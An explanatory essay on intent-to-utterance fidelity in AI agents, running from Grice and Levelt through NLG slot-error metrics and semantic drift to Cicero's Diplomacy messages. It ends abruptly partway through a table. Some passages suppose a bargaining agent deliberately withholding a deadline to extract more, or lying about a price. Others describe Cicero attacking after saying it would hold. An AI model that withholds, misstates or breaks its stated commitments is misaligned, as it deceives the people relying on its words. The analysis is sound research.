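# How an AI Agent's Intent Becomes Words, and What Is Lost on the Way

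## What it means for an agent to intend something and then say it

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Many agents do part of their work by talking, such as bargaining over prices, warning a supervisor, turning down requests or coordinating with other programs. At each turn, such an agent has to decide what to do and then put the decision into words for someone who sees only the words. Even a fluent, polite sentence can misstate the decision by leaving out a condition or adding a promise the agent never decided to make.

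For example, a program that sells second-hand electronics for its owner might receive a low bid for a laptop. It decides to make a counter-offer and tell the buyer four things: the price is 225, the buyer must collect the laptop, the offer lapses on Friday, and this is the final offer. It then writes, "I could do 225 if you pick it up, and I'll throw in the charger." The message includes the price and the collection requirement, but leaves out the deadline and the fact that the offer is final. The buyer also now expects a charger, which the program had not decided to offer.

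### The terms

*Intent* here means what the agent has settled on doing or conveying at the moment it speaks. The *utterance* is the words it sends, to a person or to another agent, and *realization* is the step that turns the one into the other. A *dialogue act* is a short formal label for what an utterance does, with its arguments in brackets. The seller's intent fits into one:

`counter(price=225, collection=buyer, expires=Friday, final=yes)`

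The notation follows He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, who built bargaining programs for goods advertised on Craigslist and wrote the opening bid "How about 150?" as propose(price=150). (They reserve the word "intent" for the label in front of the bracket; here it covers the whole decision.)

The labels that He and colleagues use are coarse on purpose. In one human dialogue they collected, a seller had listed a ten-year-old television at 275, the buyer bid 150, and the seller countered with 245 and free delivery if the buyer lived nearby. The label for that turn is counter(245), which leaves out the delivery offer. The researchers treat the act as a logical skeleton, and they also let the component that writes the sentence see the whole conversation. That works for bargaining, but it limits any later check, because someone who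 compares a reply with counter(245) cannot tell that a delivery promise is missing.

*Fidelity* is how closely an utterance matches the intent that produced it. The missing deadline is an *omission*, and the charger is an *addition*. If the program had written "I'll bring it round", that would have been a *contradiction*, because the buyer was supposed to collect it.

*Force* is how strongly an utterance commits the speaker, ranging from a suggestion to a promise or a final refusal. Philosophers use the word more broadly, for the kind of act as well as its strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat with the same content. The selling agent's message illustrates the narrower sense. "I could do 225" and "225, and that's my last word" name the same price, but a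 buyer who reads the first will probably offer 210.

### What the speaker means and what the sentence means

An instruction can leave out details that its reader will still understand. An aircraft maintenance manual, for example, contains the instruction "Reposition coupling nut." *Microplanning with Communicative Intentions*, by Stone, Doran and colleagues, points out that the knowledge behind this instruction includes a specific place for the nut and its specific function there. The instruction states neither, but a mechanic who understands the repair can infer both.

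The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished sentence meaning, which is what a sentence means in general, from speaker meaning, which is what a particular person means by it on a particular occasion. He held that speaker meaning depends entirely on what the speaker intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) illustrates his analysis with a driver who flashes her headlights at you at night. She intends you to believe that your lights are off, to recognize that she intends this, and to believe it partly because you recognize her intention. Grice's analysis requires all three intentions. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants this, but her reason for believing it is the head. On Grice's account, Herod has shown her that John is dead without meaning anything by it.

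Speakers can also communicate more than their sentences mean. If one person says he is low on gas and another answers that there is a station around the corner, the answer implies that the station is open. Grice called this a conversational implicature. Its distinguishing feature is that the speaker can cancel it without contradiction by adding "but I don't know whether it is open".

The laptop message divides along the same lines. Literally, "I could do 225 if you pick it up" describes what the seller is able to do under a condition, but a seller normally means it as an offer. It also implies that delivery would cost extra, though the seller could cancel that implication by adding that delivery is free. Checking which parts of the intent appear in words is therefore too crude a test of fidelity. A fair test compares the intent with what a competent buyer would understand from the message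 in context. The Friday deadline fails even this more generous test because nothing in the bargaining would let the buyer work it out, whereas the mechanic can work out where the nut goes from knowing the repair.

### Deciding and wording in human speech

Treating the decision and the wording as separate steps has roots in the psychology of speech, above all in the model Levelt presented in *Speaking* (1989), which he assembled from his own and others' earlier proposals. Builders of text generators adopted some of its vocabulary, and Stone and colleagues trace their term "microplanning" to it.

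In Levelt's model, the Conceptualizer forms an intention and selects information that will make it plain to the listener. It then gives each piece a topic and a focus. The result is a *preverbal message*, a structure of concepts without words. The Formulator finds words for the concepts, arranges them grammatically and plans their sounds. The Articulator moves the muscles to produce those sounds. Meanwhile, speakers monitor themselves with the same comprehension system they use to understand other people, and they can check the inner plan before they say it aloud. One speaker in Levelt's data said "To the left side of the purple disk is a v-, a horizontal line". Presumably the speaker had "vertical" ready, compared it with the intended meaning and stopped at the first consonant.

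Levelt's main example is a college applicant whom two academics interviewed about Shakespeare. One of them asked whether *Othello* was a tragedy of circumstance or of character. The other had asked nearly the same question some minutes before, and the applicant had confessed that he didn't know. After a long silence he said, "I I don't know the way . . . play WELL enough sir." Levelt reads the silence as a conflict between reminding the academic of the earlier question and politely admitting ignorance again. The situation required the applicant to say that he couldn't answer. He never said so, but he did reveal that he knew the play to some extent. Levelt explains both the omission and the addition as deliberate choices about content. The applicant was hardly thinking of a "way", however, and Levelt takes that word for an accidental blend of the sounds of "well" and "play".

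All of this is reconstructed from a transcript, and Levelt concedes that some of it can never be known. The architecture is also conjectural. In his model the Formulator sends nothing back to the Conceptualizer, so speakers notice problems with their wording only by attending to their own inner or outer speech. He called such assumptions "strong and vulnerable hypotheses". A few years later, *The ability to speak* (Levelt, 1995) still rated the Conceptualizer as the component that psychologists understood least.

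### Where an AI system keeps its intent

With software, an observer can sometimes inspect what Levelt had to guess. How much depends on where the intent sits.

In some systems a *planner*, a component that chooses the move, writes the intent as a data record and passes it to a text generator. Anyone can then compare the sentence directly with the record, term by term. This check covers only what the record contains, as the vanished television delivery showed, and it doesn't establish whether the system will later act on the record.

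Most current chat agents have no such record, because a language model does the deciding and the wording together. A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token of the conversation so far into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer a mechanism called attention lets the list at one position draw on the lists at earlier positions, so that "racket" near "tennis" ends up with different numbers from "racket" near "neighbours". The numbers that the layers compute along the way are the model's *activations*. They differ from its weights, which training has fixed, in that the model computes them afresh for every text. At the end the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it and runs the model again. For a conversation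 c and a reply made of the tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the probability of the whole reply is

P(reply | c) = P(x₁ | c) · P(x₂ | c, x₁) · P(x₃ | c, x₁, x₂) · …

No term in this product represents an intent. If the model has settled on 225 before it writes "225", that choice must be encoded in its activations or in text it has already written. Each chosen token also becomes input for the next step, so the wording can affect the model's later decisions, much as Levelt's speaker can change what he says next after attending to his own words.

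Text already written is the easier of the two to examine. Many models produce *written reasoning* before the answer, often in a space that the recipient does not see. An observer can read there that the offer should lapse on Friday and then check whether the message includes that deadline. To find out whether the reasoning produced the message, a researcher has to intervene, for example by changing Friday to Monday in the reasoning and seeing whether the message changes too. The reasoning is also made of words and may be as incomplete as the message.

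Researchers can't read hidden activations directly, but they can train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts a labelled fact, such as whether the agent will lower its price in its next message. If the probe succeeds on conversations outside its training data, the activations contain that information in a form the probe can extract. The model may not use that information, however, and finding out again requires altering the activations and checking whether its words change accordingly. A probe also predicts only what its training labels cover, so a probe for the price gives no information about the deadline.

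Calling any of these an intent implies no claim about minds. The word here means a record, a passage of reasoning or a pattern of activations that an observer can compare with the agent's words and later actions. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model's output means anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that an expression has a meaning on a given occasion only through the speaker's communicative intentions and other attitudes, and that language models have none, so their output means nothing. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reject the first premise, using evidence about people. A tennis player who intends to say "racket" but says "bat" has still uttered the word "bat", with its ordinary meaning. On their view, meaning comes from the conventions of the language and the causal history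 of its words, and they attribute no mental states to chatbots. Their example is strong, and it is also a small fidelity error, since an observer can describe it only by distinguishing what the speaker intended from what the words mean. The dispute need not be settled for the laptop sale, because the buyer will read the message as English and act on it.

### Four histories behind one message

Suppose the buyer replies on Saturday that 225 is fine, and the agent refuses to sell at that price. This is a *broken commitment*, a stated action that the speaker does not carry out, whatever the reason. At least four histories could have led to the same message and refusal.

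The first is an accident of wording. The agent had settled on the Friday deadline and decided to tell the buyer about it, but the deadline was dropped during realization. People rarely make comparable slips. Levelt estimates that speakers get fewer than one in a thousand word choices wrong, and gives the example of a speaker who said "Don't burn your toes" when he meant fingers. That sentence is grammatical, so nothing in its form shows the listener the mistake, and the same is true of the laptop message.

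The agent may instead have settled on Friday as the deadline and deliberately not mentioned it, so that it could ask for more on Saturday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying: making a statement you believe to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. Silence is not a statement, so withholding the deadline is not a lie under this definition. Some writers object that withholding true information in order to deceive is also lying, but that erases the useful distinction between lying and deceiving on purpose. A true statement can also mislead. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She went out with him last night, but she answers only that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true.

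The agent would have been lying if it had never been willing to sell at 225 and had named that price to keep the buyer away from a rival. Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, even if the facts turn out otherwise. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner sends his captors to a cemetery, convinced that the man they want is elsewhere. The man happens to be in the cemetery, but on the traditional definition the prisoner has still lied. Fidelity does not depend on truth either, because an agent can faithfully report a mistaken belief. Two parts of the definition are hard to apply to software. Belief and the aim to deceive need operational stand-ins, such as a record that 225 is unavailable together with a goal that the buyer should think otherwise. The addressee must also be someone the speaker takes for a person, so a false message from one agent to another would not count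 as a lie, however much damage it did.

Finally, the agent's intent may have changed after it sent the message. The agent was willing to sell at 225 with no deadline, and its message matched that intent, but on Friday somebody else bid 250. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on speech acts describes a remedy that speakers have. A person who promised something on Monday can take it back on Wednesday if the other party allows it, which ends the commitment, though the person still made the promise on Monday. If the agent doesn't send such a retraction, the buyer is left relying on an offer that no longer exists.

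The message and the refusal are not enough for the buyer to tell which of these histories occurred. To tell the lie from the change of plan, an investigator needs a record of the agent's intent at the time the message was sent, and a copy from Saturday is not sufficient. To tell the accident from the withholding, the investigator also needs to know, for each part of the intent, whether the agent had decided to tell the buyer about it or to withhold it. The dialogue act above does not include this information.

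## Turning a chosen act into a sentence in systems with a separate planner

A program that stores its decision as a record still needs a way to turn the record into English. Builders of text generators split that job into stages long before today's language models, and the stages still make a good list of the places where an intent can go wrong. Stone and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as a pipeline: a content planner picks and organizes the facts, a microplanner finds linguistic terms for them, and a final component handles grammar and layout. (Engineers often call only this final component "realization"; here it is *grammatical realization*.)

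### What each stage can lose

Suppose that, besides the four terms of its counter-offer, the laptop seller's program has notes that the lid is scratched, that the owner once dropped the laptop, and that the manufacturer replaced the screen in a recall unrelated to the fall.

*Content determination* is the choice of which facts to send. It depends on the reader, the space available and how surprising each fact is. A program reporting on a sick baby might tell a doctor about drops in the heart rate and a parent about the morphine drip, and a 160-character text message might hold only one of these facts. If the laptop program leaves out the scratch as a minor detail, no later stage will restore it, because later stages work only on the facts they receive.

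*Ordering* puts the facts in sequence. "I dropped it once. The screen is new." Both sentences are true, but most buyers will conclude that the fall broke the old screen.

*Aggregation* merges short statements into longer ones. If "John went to the shop" and "John bought an apple" become "John went to the shop and bought an apple", a reader will assume that the apple came from the shop. This problem is more serious in the laptop offer, where the record specifies that the buyer collects the laptop and that the offer expires on Friday. A program might merge these into "225 if you pick it up by Friday", which makes Friday the deadline for collecting the laptop instead of for accepting the offer. A buyer who accepts on Thursday and plans to collect on Sunday would then break the terms of the message, even though the record allows it.

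The next task is to choose *referring expressions*, the phrases that pick out particular things. The standard formal requirement is that every property in the description must be true of the intended object, and every other object the reader might consider must lack at least one of those properties. If the seller has two laptops for sale, "the silver laptop" works only if the other one isn't silver. Too many properties can also mislead. If you ask a guest to sit by the brown wooden table, they may look around for a second table. Expressions for times are often vague, and people disagree about whether "by Friday" includes Friday.

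Grammatical realization supplies verb forms, agreement and word order. A change from "will" to "could" at this stage, or during the choice of words just before it, turns a firm offer into a tentative one.

### SPUD and its record of the interpretation

These tasks interfere with one another. A modifier that identifies an object may also give the reader new information about it, and a merged sentence may need different descriptions from the two it replaced. Stone and colleagues built SPUD, short for "sentence planning using description", to handle the microplanning tasks in a single search. While it builds a sentence, SPUD keeps an explicit structure, which they call the *communicative intent*, that shows how the words are supposed to convey the information.

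Their main example is another line from the aircraft manual, "Slide coupling nut onto elbow to uncover fuel-line sealing ring." The ring seals the joint between two pipes and the nut sits over it, so a mechanic has to move the nut to inspect the ring. SPUD's structure for the sentence has three parts. The *assertion* is what the sentence adds to the shared record of the conversation, here that the mechanic is to move the nut along the fuel line onto the elbow in order to uncover the ring. The *presupposition* is what the record must already contain for the mechanic to work out which nut, elbow and ring are meant. The *pragmatic* part links the form of the sentence to the situation. The imperative is appropriate because these instructions are military orders, and the missing "the" is normal in such manuals.

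Each element of the sentence has its own share of these three parts. SPUD searches through the combinations its grammar allows, and it can check an unfinished sentence for facts it has yet to convey and for descriptions that still fit more than one object. Given the laptop record, a generator of this kind would detect that the unfinished sentence "I could do 225 if you pick it up" does not yet express the Friday deadline.

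The check depends on what the speaker assumes about the listener. If the speaker wrongly assumes that the mechanic knows which fitting is the elbow, the structure will be complete but the instruction will still fail. SPUD also needs a formal grammar and formal knowledge of its domain. Providing these is feasible for coupling nuts, but harder for a conversation in which a buyer may bring up scratches, a sick mother or a missing helmet.

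### Bargaining with coarse acts

He and colleagues accepted an incomplete record for that reason. Their program has a parser, a manager and a generator.

The parser turns each incoming message into a coarse act by trying handwritten rules in order and using the first that fits. The first mention of a price becomes a proposal, a new price becomes a counter-offer, and phrases such as "that works" become agreement. A message becomes "inform" if the previous act was a question. When the television's buyer asked about scratches, the seller answered that there were none and that the set had a new lamp. The parser labels this whole reply "inform", and the act includes none of what the seller said.

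The manager is a neural network that picks the next act from fewer than ten kinds, based on the sequence of past acts and the description of the sale. It represents prices on a scale from 0, the agent's bottom line, to 1, its target. The manager can learn by imitating human dialogues or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more of a numerical reward. In a hybrid version, a simpler statistical model predicts the next kind of act from the previous two, and handwritten rules set the price, for instance halfway between the two current offers.

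The generator reuses sentences from human dialogues, stored with the prices removed. It looks for sentences that express the chosen kind of act and that replied to the same kind of act as the message it must now answer. It ranks these by how similar the message before each one is to the current message, samples one from the top of the list and fills in the price. When the manager chooses "inform", the content of the answer comes from what someone wrote in reply to a similar question, perhaps about a different item. Nothing in the procedure checks the answer against the item for sale. In one published chat, the seller of a fitness tracker told the program, which was playing the buyer, that it had a black band and a white band. The program replied, "i see, so you bought an extra one by mistake?" and the seller had to correct it. No coarse act contains a mistaken purchase, so that detail came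 entirely from the generator.

To evaluate the design, the researchers hired crowd workers to bargain with either one of the programs or another worker. The workers then rated from 1 to 5 whether their partner had shown reasonable human behaviour. The comparison programs had no acts and learned to produce words directly from the conversation. The reinforcement-learning versions used three rewards: utility (a good price for the agent), fairness (an equal outcome) and length (a long conversation). These are the results for the Craigslist task.

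| Partner | Human-likeness (1–5) | Conversations ending in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.3 | 91% |
| Imitation, words | 3.0 | 75% |
| Imitation, acts | 3.3 | 84% |
| Imitation, acts, with pricing rules | 3.6 | 75% |
| Utility reward, words | 1.7 | 31% |
| Utility reward, acts | 2.8 | 22% |
| Fairness reward, words | 1.8 | 75% |
| Fairness reward, acts | 3.0 | 68% |
| Length reward, words | 1.9 | 85% |
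| Length reward, acts | 3.0 | 40% |

When reinforcement learning was applied to words, the agents repeated a few stock sentences. The three most common made up 81.6% of all utterances under the utility reward, and 100% under both the fairness and the length reward. The utility agent almost always opened with "i can pick it up" and then named its target price. A seller would take that sentence as an offer to collect the item, but the agent used it in nearly every conversation, so it carried no information about what this buyer had decided.

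The agents that learned over acts kept their human sentences, because training changed only the manager. But under the utility reward, both kinds of agent still learned to insist on their price, and most conversations ended without a deal. He et al. attribute this to the simulated partner used in training, which tended to give in after a few turns of insistence, whereas real people got annoyed. Rules that made the agent compromise a little gave it the highest human-likeness score of any program.

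The difference between the imitators' scores of 3.0 and 3.3 is not statistically significant. He and colleagues contradict themselves about which imitator came closer to human statistics. By their own figures, the act-based one was closer on utility, fairness and agreement, and the word-based one on length. More importantly for fidelity, the workers rated behaviour, and nobody compared the sentences with the acts behind them. The experiment therefore shows that a separate planner keeps the language humanlike under optimization, but not how often the language expressed the planner's decision.

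### How optimization changes what words mean

Training can also cause *semantic drift*, in which every sentence stays fluent but what it stands for changes. This is harder to spot than stock phrases. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) analyses it in a game small enough to solve on paper.

An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends either "push red" or "push blue". An executor receives only the message and presses a button. A triangle calls for red and a square for blue, and the pair earns a reward when the executor presses the right button. Let *i* be the probability that the instructor sends the command that is correct in English, and *e* the probability that the executor does what the command means in English. Two mistakes cancel out, so the chance of success is

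i·e + (1 − i)(1 − e)

This equals 1 when both probabilities are 1 or both are 0. In the second case, "push blue" reliably makes the executor press red. The reward depends on the shape and the button, not on the message, so training does not favor using words with their English meanings.

Suppose the executor starts out mostly right, with *e* = 0.7, and the instructor mostly wrong, with *i* = 0.2. They succeed 38% of the time. Each step of training moves *i* in proportion to *e* − ½, which is +0.2, and moves *e* in proportion to *i* − ½, which is −0.3. Because *e* falls faster than *i* rises, *e* drops below one half before *i* can climb above it, and then both fall towards 0. Jacob and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the two starting values add up to less than 1.

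A much larger test used a strategy game in which an instructor model picks one of 500 common human commands and an executor model controls the units. Both models first learned from human games. Reinforcement learning on wins and losses then raised their win rate from 30.3% to 65.7%, but the executor now sometimes built spearmen when the command called for swordmen. This is probably because spearmen are slightly stronger in this game, so an executor that built them by mistake won more often, and training reinforced the mistake. Every command was still a sentence that a human player had written, but someone reading the log would sometimes have been wrong about which units were built.

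To counter drift, Jacob and colleagues train on several tasks at once, with a separate instructor for each task and one shared executor. In the button game, the second task reverses the colours, so a triangle calls for blue. The two instructors start out behaving the same way, so at first their effects on the executor cancel out. Meanwhile, each instructor learns to send the command that gets the right button pressed, which is the English one because the executor mostly follows English. Jacob and colleagues prove that this removes drift in the button game if the executor starts out following English more than half the time. In the strategy game, it only reduced drift. The probability that the executor built a different unit from the one in the command, summed over all unit types, fell from 2.98 to 1.98. Paired with an instructor that had learned only from human players, the multitask executor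 won 60.7% of its games and the ordinary one 48.4%.

Designers can also keep training the model on human language while it learns from rewards, which penalizes unusual uses of words. He and colleagues deliberately did not do this in their experiments with a second game, in which two players divide books, hats and balls. The word-level agents in that game therefore lacked a known protection, so the comparison may favor the act-based design.

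A third option is to reward the speaker when a listener model can reconstruct the intent from the utterance:

reward = task reward + β · log P(intent | utterance)

Here P is the probability that the listener model assigns to the true intent, and β sets how much it counts. The button game shows a weakness in this idea. Its reward already depends on whether the executor can recover the shape from the message, and a private code earns the full reward. To rule that out, designers have to train the listener on human language and then freeze it, because a listener that keeps learning with the speaker can learn the code too. Even a frozen listener doesn't prevent additions, because it might recover all four terms of the laptop offer from a message that also promises a charger.

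### Counting missing and added slots

With an explicit record, fidelity can become a number. Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2015), in *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, built a generator for a telephone-style assistant that recommends restaurants and hotels in San Francisco. Each field in a dialogue act is a *slot*, and their *slot error rate* is

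ERR = (p + q) / N

where p is the number of slots missing from the sentence, q the number of slots it adds, and N the number of slots in the act. The laptop offer has four slots. The message left out the deadline and the finality of the offer, and it added a charger, so its slot error rate is (2 + 1) / 4 = 75%.

A person reading the message gets that figure, but the program that Wen and colleagues used would get a lower one. Their network writes a placeholder such as "[price]" and the program fills in the value from the record. This makes a wrong value unlikely and lets the program count slots by looking for placeholders. A yes/no slot such as final=yes has no placeholder because any number of phrases could express it, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their count can't handle such slots. The charger has no slot. Counting placeholders would therefore find only one of the laptop message's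 three errors, the missing Friday, and give a score of 25%.

A sentence can also mention every slot and still be wrong. One of their published examples starts from a record that the Red Victorian is the only hotel near Haight that takes credit cards and has internet. One output reads that it "is the only hotel near haight and accepts credit cards and has internet", which means there are no other hotels in the area. Another lists the same features but drops "only". The formula misses these errors because "only" belongs to the type of the act, which it doesn't count. Entailment tests, which check whether one statement follows from another, suit such cases better ("How to measure whether the words carry the intent").

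### Templates and reranking

The simplest safeguard is a *template*, a sentence that a person writes in advance with slots for the values: "My final price is [price]. You would need to collect it, and the offer ends on [day]." If the template has a slot for every value, the program can't leave one out. In the San Francisco tests, a handcrafted generator that engineers had developed over a long period made no slot errors in either domain.

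Its sentences were also the least like the ones people wrote. On BLEU, which scores from 0 to 1 how many word sequences a text shares with human versions, it scored 0.451 for restaurants, while the best neural network scored 0.731. Wen and colleagues consider conversation with such generators tedious because they repeat the same stilted sentences. Their human judges never rated the handcrafted generator, so the evidence that it reduces variety comes from the BLEU score and the researchers' own experience.

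*Reranking* allows more variety. The program writes several candidate sentences, scores them and discards the worst. Wen and colleagues generated 20 candidates for each act and ranked them by how probable the wording was, with a heavy penalty for slot errors. They also gave the network a list of numbers that represents the act and works as a checklist. The network learns to lower a slot's number towards zero as it writes the phrase for that slot, and training penalizes any numbers still above zero at the end of the sentence.

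The best version had slot error rates of 0.46% for restaurants and 0.41% for hotels, compared with 8.70% and 5.35% for an older statistical method. These are historical figures from a narrow task with about two slots per act. They also make the method look better than it was, because the reranker had already discarded candidates using the same error count that the researchers reported. *Semantic Refinement GRU-based Neural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2017) found that slot errors rose when its generator ran without its reranker. The human judges in San Francisco noticed a smaller difference than the error rates suggest. When they scored whether a sentence contained everything in the act, they gave the older method 2.46 out of 3 and the best network 2.58.

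Some businesses value predictability more than variety. *Planning for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Muise, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) describes customer-service agents built at IBM in which each dialogue action corresponds to a single utterance. A designer writes "Where are you going?" once, attaches it to the action of asking for a destination and lists the possible outcomes: a valid place, a cancelled trip or a reply the system can't interpret. The planner arranges the actions without handling any language. For a car-inspection agent, seven actions produced a plan with 63 nodes and 272 connections. Realization is a lookup, so its fidelity depends on how well the designer matched each sentence to its action.

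### Error rates with language models

A language model can write from a record without templates or special training. *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* tested this on WebNLG, a collection of subject-predicate-object facts that a system must put into sentences. In the 2025 study, six specialists checked the output of three systems on the same 100 inputs. They marked a *major hallucination* where a text contained a fact that the data did not support, which in this report's terms is an addition or a contradiction.

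| System | Major hallucinations | Minor hallucinations, such as misspelt names | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, an older language model | 40% | 22% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3, following a prompt | 5% | 7% | 6% |
| Rules written by agents running on GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 6% |

These are percentages of texts with at least one error, so they aren't directly comparable with the slot error rates from 2015. The sample is also small. A system that hallucinated in 2% of texts would produce 100 texts without a hallucination about one time in eight. Llama 3.3 is well behind the models of late 2026, so its 5% is not a good estimate for a current model.

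The third system uses a new form of template, a program of explicit rules. Language models write the program, and from then on it produces the text. On this test it was no less fluent than the prompted model. The specialists found awkward or ungrammatical language in 19% of its texts and in 22% of Llama's. An earlier system of the same kind, in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (2025), sometimes hallucinated, partly because its training texts came from a language model and may have contained hallucinations themselves. But its typical rule is only five lines of code, so a programmer can look for the faulty line and correct it for every later text.

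Omissions are the errors the rules did not reduce, and some current checks are poorly suited to finding them. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) has a language model mark each faulty stretch of text as incorrect, not checkable against the data, misleading or otherwise problematic, but a missing deadline leaves no text to mark. Prompts do address both omissions and additions. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), for example, prompts the model to leave out no fact, add none, infer nothing and keep every number and date exactly as given.

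### Language models that only voice a decision

Several recent systems use a conventional program to make decisions and a language model to phrase them. Cicero, an agent that wrote messages from planned moves, divided the work the same way. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents run an online business, uses this design for the suppliers that the agents bargain with. A fixed algorithm makes every price, concession and walk-away decision, and a language model turns each decision into chat, so persuasion can affect a supplier's wording but not its price. If a language model ran the supplier entirely, prices would vary from one run to the next, and a persuasive agent could talk the supplier below its own minimum.

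The prompt in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, is meant to leave the language model little freedom. The model receives an action, a price, a sentiment and a strategic cue, with a warning that the simulator has already fixed them. It must repeat the exact price and add no new information. The prompt can also set levels of aggressiveness, verbosity and politeness, which can change the force of the offer. A model that has to sound aggressive about an ordinary offer of 225 could easily write "take it or leave it", which presents the offer as final when the simulator did not make it final.

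*FishBargain* (2025) comes closest to the laptop sale. It bargains on behalf of sellers, and its developers collected real conversations from Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. A planner picks an action, such as a counter-offer, and a persuasive technique. A separate sampler draws a random price between two bounds, which depend on the buyer's latest offer and the seller's minimum. The language model then writes the message from the action, technique, price and conversation so far. The planner's choices can't include a collection requirement or a deadline, so if the message mentions either, the language model supplied it, just as the retrieval generator supplied the answer behind "inform".

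The same question arises for robots, about claims as well as offers. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) proposes a kitchen robot in which a reasoning program makes the decisions and a language model translates its symbols into speech, but the paper's three experiments all concern how the robot understands people. *Factored Reasoning with Inner Speech and Persistent Memory for Evidence-Grounded Human–Robot Interaction* (Belcamino, Kilina and colleagues, 2026) addresses how a robot speaks, using a dietary assistant. It argues that when one generation step both makes a decision and explains it, the explanation can be fluent and still differ from what the system retrieved or checked. Its design separates the internal text that controls the robot from the text the robot speaks, and requires spoken claims to be based on the conversation's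 context and database query results.

A model may still make changes when its prompt forbids them. If the model voicing an *E-Commerce Bench* supplier wrote the wrong price, the agent would be bargaining over one figure while the algorithm held another. The benchmark already uses a fixed parser to extract offers and acceptances from the agent's messages. A similar parser could catch a wrong price in the supplier's messages before they are sent, but it would miss an added promise, such as one to include the charger.

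## Cicero, an agent that wrote messages from planned moves

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, an agent built at Meta that negotiated in free-form English. A planner chose its moves, a language model wrote messages based on them, and a set of filters discarded messages that looked wrong or unwise. Such messages are harder to check than a stated price, because an agent coordinating armies with six rivals has much more to express and good reasons to withhold some of it.

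### The game

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each run a European power in the years before the First World War. They compete for 34 supply centres on a map of 75 regions, and anyone who holds 18 centres wins outright. Each turn, the players first negotiate in private, two at a time, and then all submit their orders at once. They are free to break their agreements. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including another player's. An attack that has no more support than the defence usually fails, so players need each other's help.

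Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiations. The researchers didn't tell its opponents that one of the players was a program. On average, it scored 25.8% of the points in a game, compared with 12.4% for the 82 people it played against.

### What counted as an intent

Bakhtin and colleagues define the intent of a message as the most likely set of actions that sender and recipient will take if neither says anything more. It covers the current turn and several later ones. In one of their examples, Italy wants to move from Greece into Bulgaria with Austrian help, so its intent includes these two orders:

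`Italy: Greece → Bulgaria`
`Austria: Serbia supports Greece → Bulgaria`

From an intent like this, the language model might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

The record is much more exact than an act such as counter(245), because it gives an order for every unit. But half of it is the other player's moves, which Cicero can't decide. The record also doesn't specify whether the message should ask, offer or warn, or how firmly it should do so. The same set of orders could produce either "I might support you" or "I will definitely support you."

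### Labelling 12.9 million messages

Bakhtin and colleagues trained the language model on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games that people had played online. The site had stored the players' messages and orders, but nobody had recorded what the players intended when they wrote each message.

The submitted orders would have made poor labels. If a player promised support and then attacked, training on the attack would teach the model that "I'll support you" is a way to express an attack. An honest player's order can also differ from their message, because they may write "I'll hold", mean it, and then change plans after three more messages.

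The researchers therefore trained a separate model to predict players' orders from the board and the conversation, and used its predictions as labels. To limit the effect of lies, they removed from its training data the 5% of turns after which they estimated the other player was most likely to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". To exclude later changes of plan, they cut off each conversation at the message they wanted to label. They then added two invented lines in which both players confirmed that they had entered "those orders", so that the model would predict the players' orders as if the conversation had ended there.

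The researchers tested the labels on 194 hand-annotated messages. For example, "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" corresponds to an order for the army in Munich. A simpler baseline model predicted the annotated orders for 77% of the messages. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy conversation raised this to 87%, adding the invented confirmations raised it to 93%, and removing the suspicious turns raised it to 97%.

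A prediction passed this test if it contained the annotated orders, whatever else it contained. That is reasonable for a label, but the language model was trained on intents that listed orders for all of two players' units over several turns, paired with messages that often mentioned only one of them. People leave most of their plans out of any given message, and the model learned to do the same, since nothing in this training treated an omission as an error.

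### How the planner supplied the intent

During play, the planner's choice took the place of the label. The planner first predicted what the other players would do, taking into account both what would benefit them and what people tend to do after such a conversation. It then chose the action *a* with the highest value of

expected score(a) + λ · log τ(a)

The expected score runs from 0 to 1. τ(a) is the probability that a human player in Cicero's position would choose *a* after the same conversation, and λ is 0.003. People usually do what they say they will, so the τ term slightly favors the moves Cicero has said it will make.

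Suppose Cicero has told Germany that it will hold its position, and this makes holding ten times as probable as attacking. The bonus for holding is then only 0.003 × log 10, or about 0.007 with natural logarithms, so Cicero will still attack if it expects to gain more than 0.7 percentage points of the final score by attacking.

Cicero gave the language model the action it currently planned to play as its own half of the intent. For the recipient's half, it shortlisted actions the recipient might plausibly take and chose the one that would help Cicero most. A model that imitated human players filled in the later turns. The planner hadn't looked that far ahead, so a message about next year reflected a guess at what a person would do in Cicero's place.

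### Did the messages match the plan?

Two expert players who helped write the paper rated messages in 126 game situations without knowing which version of the model had written them. These are their ratings before any filtering.

| What the language model received | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.90% | 76.19% | 20.64% |
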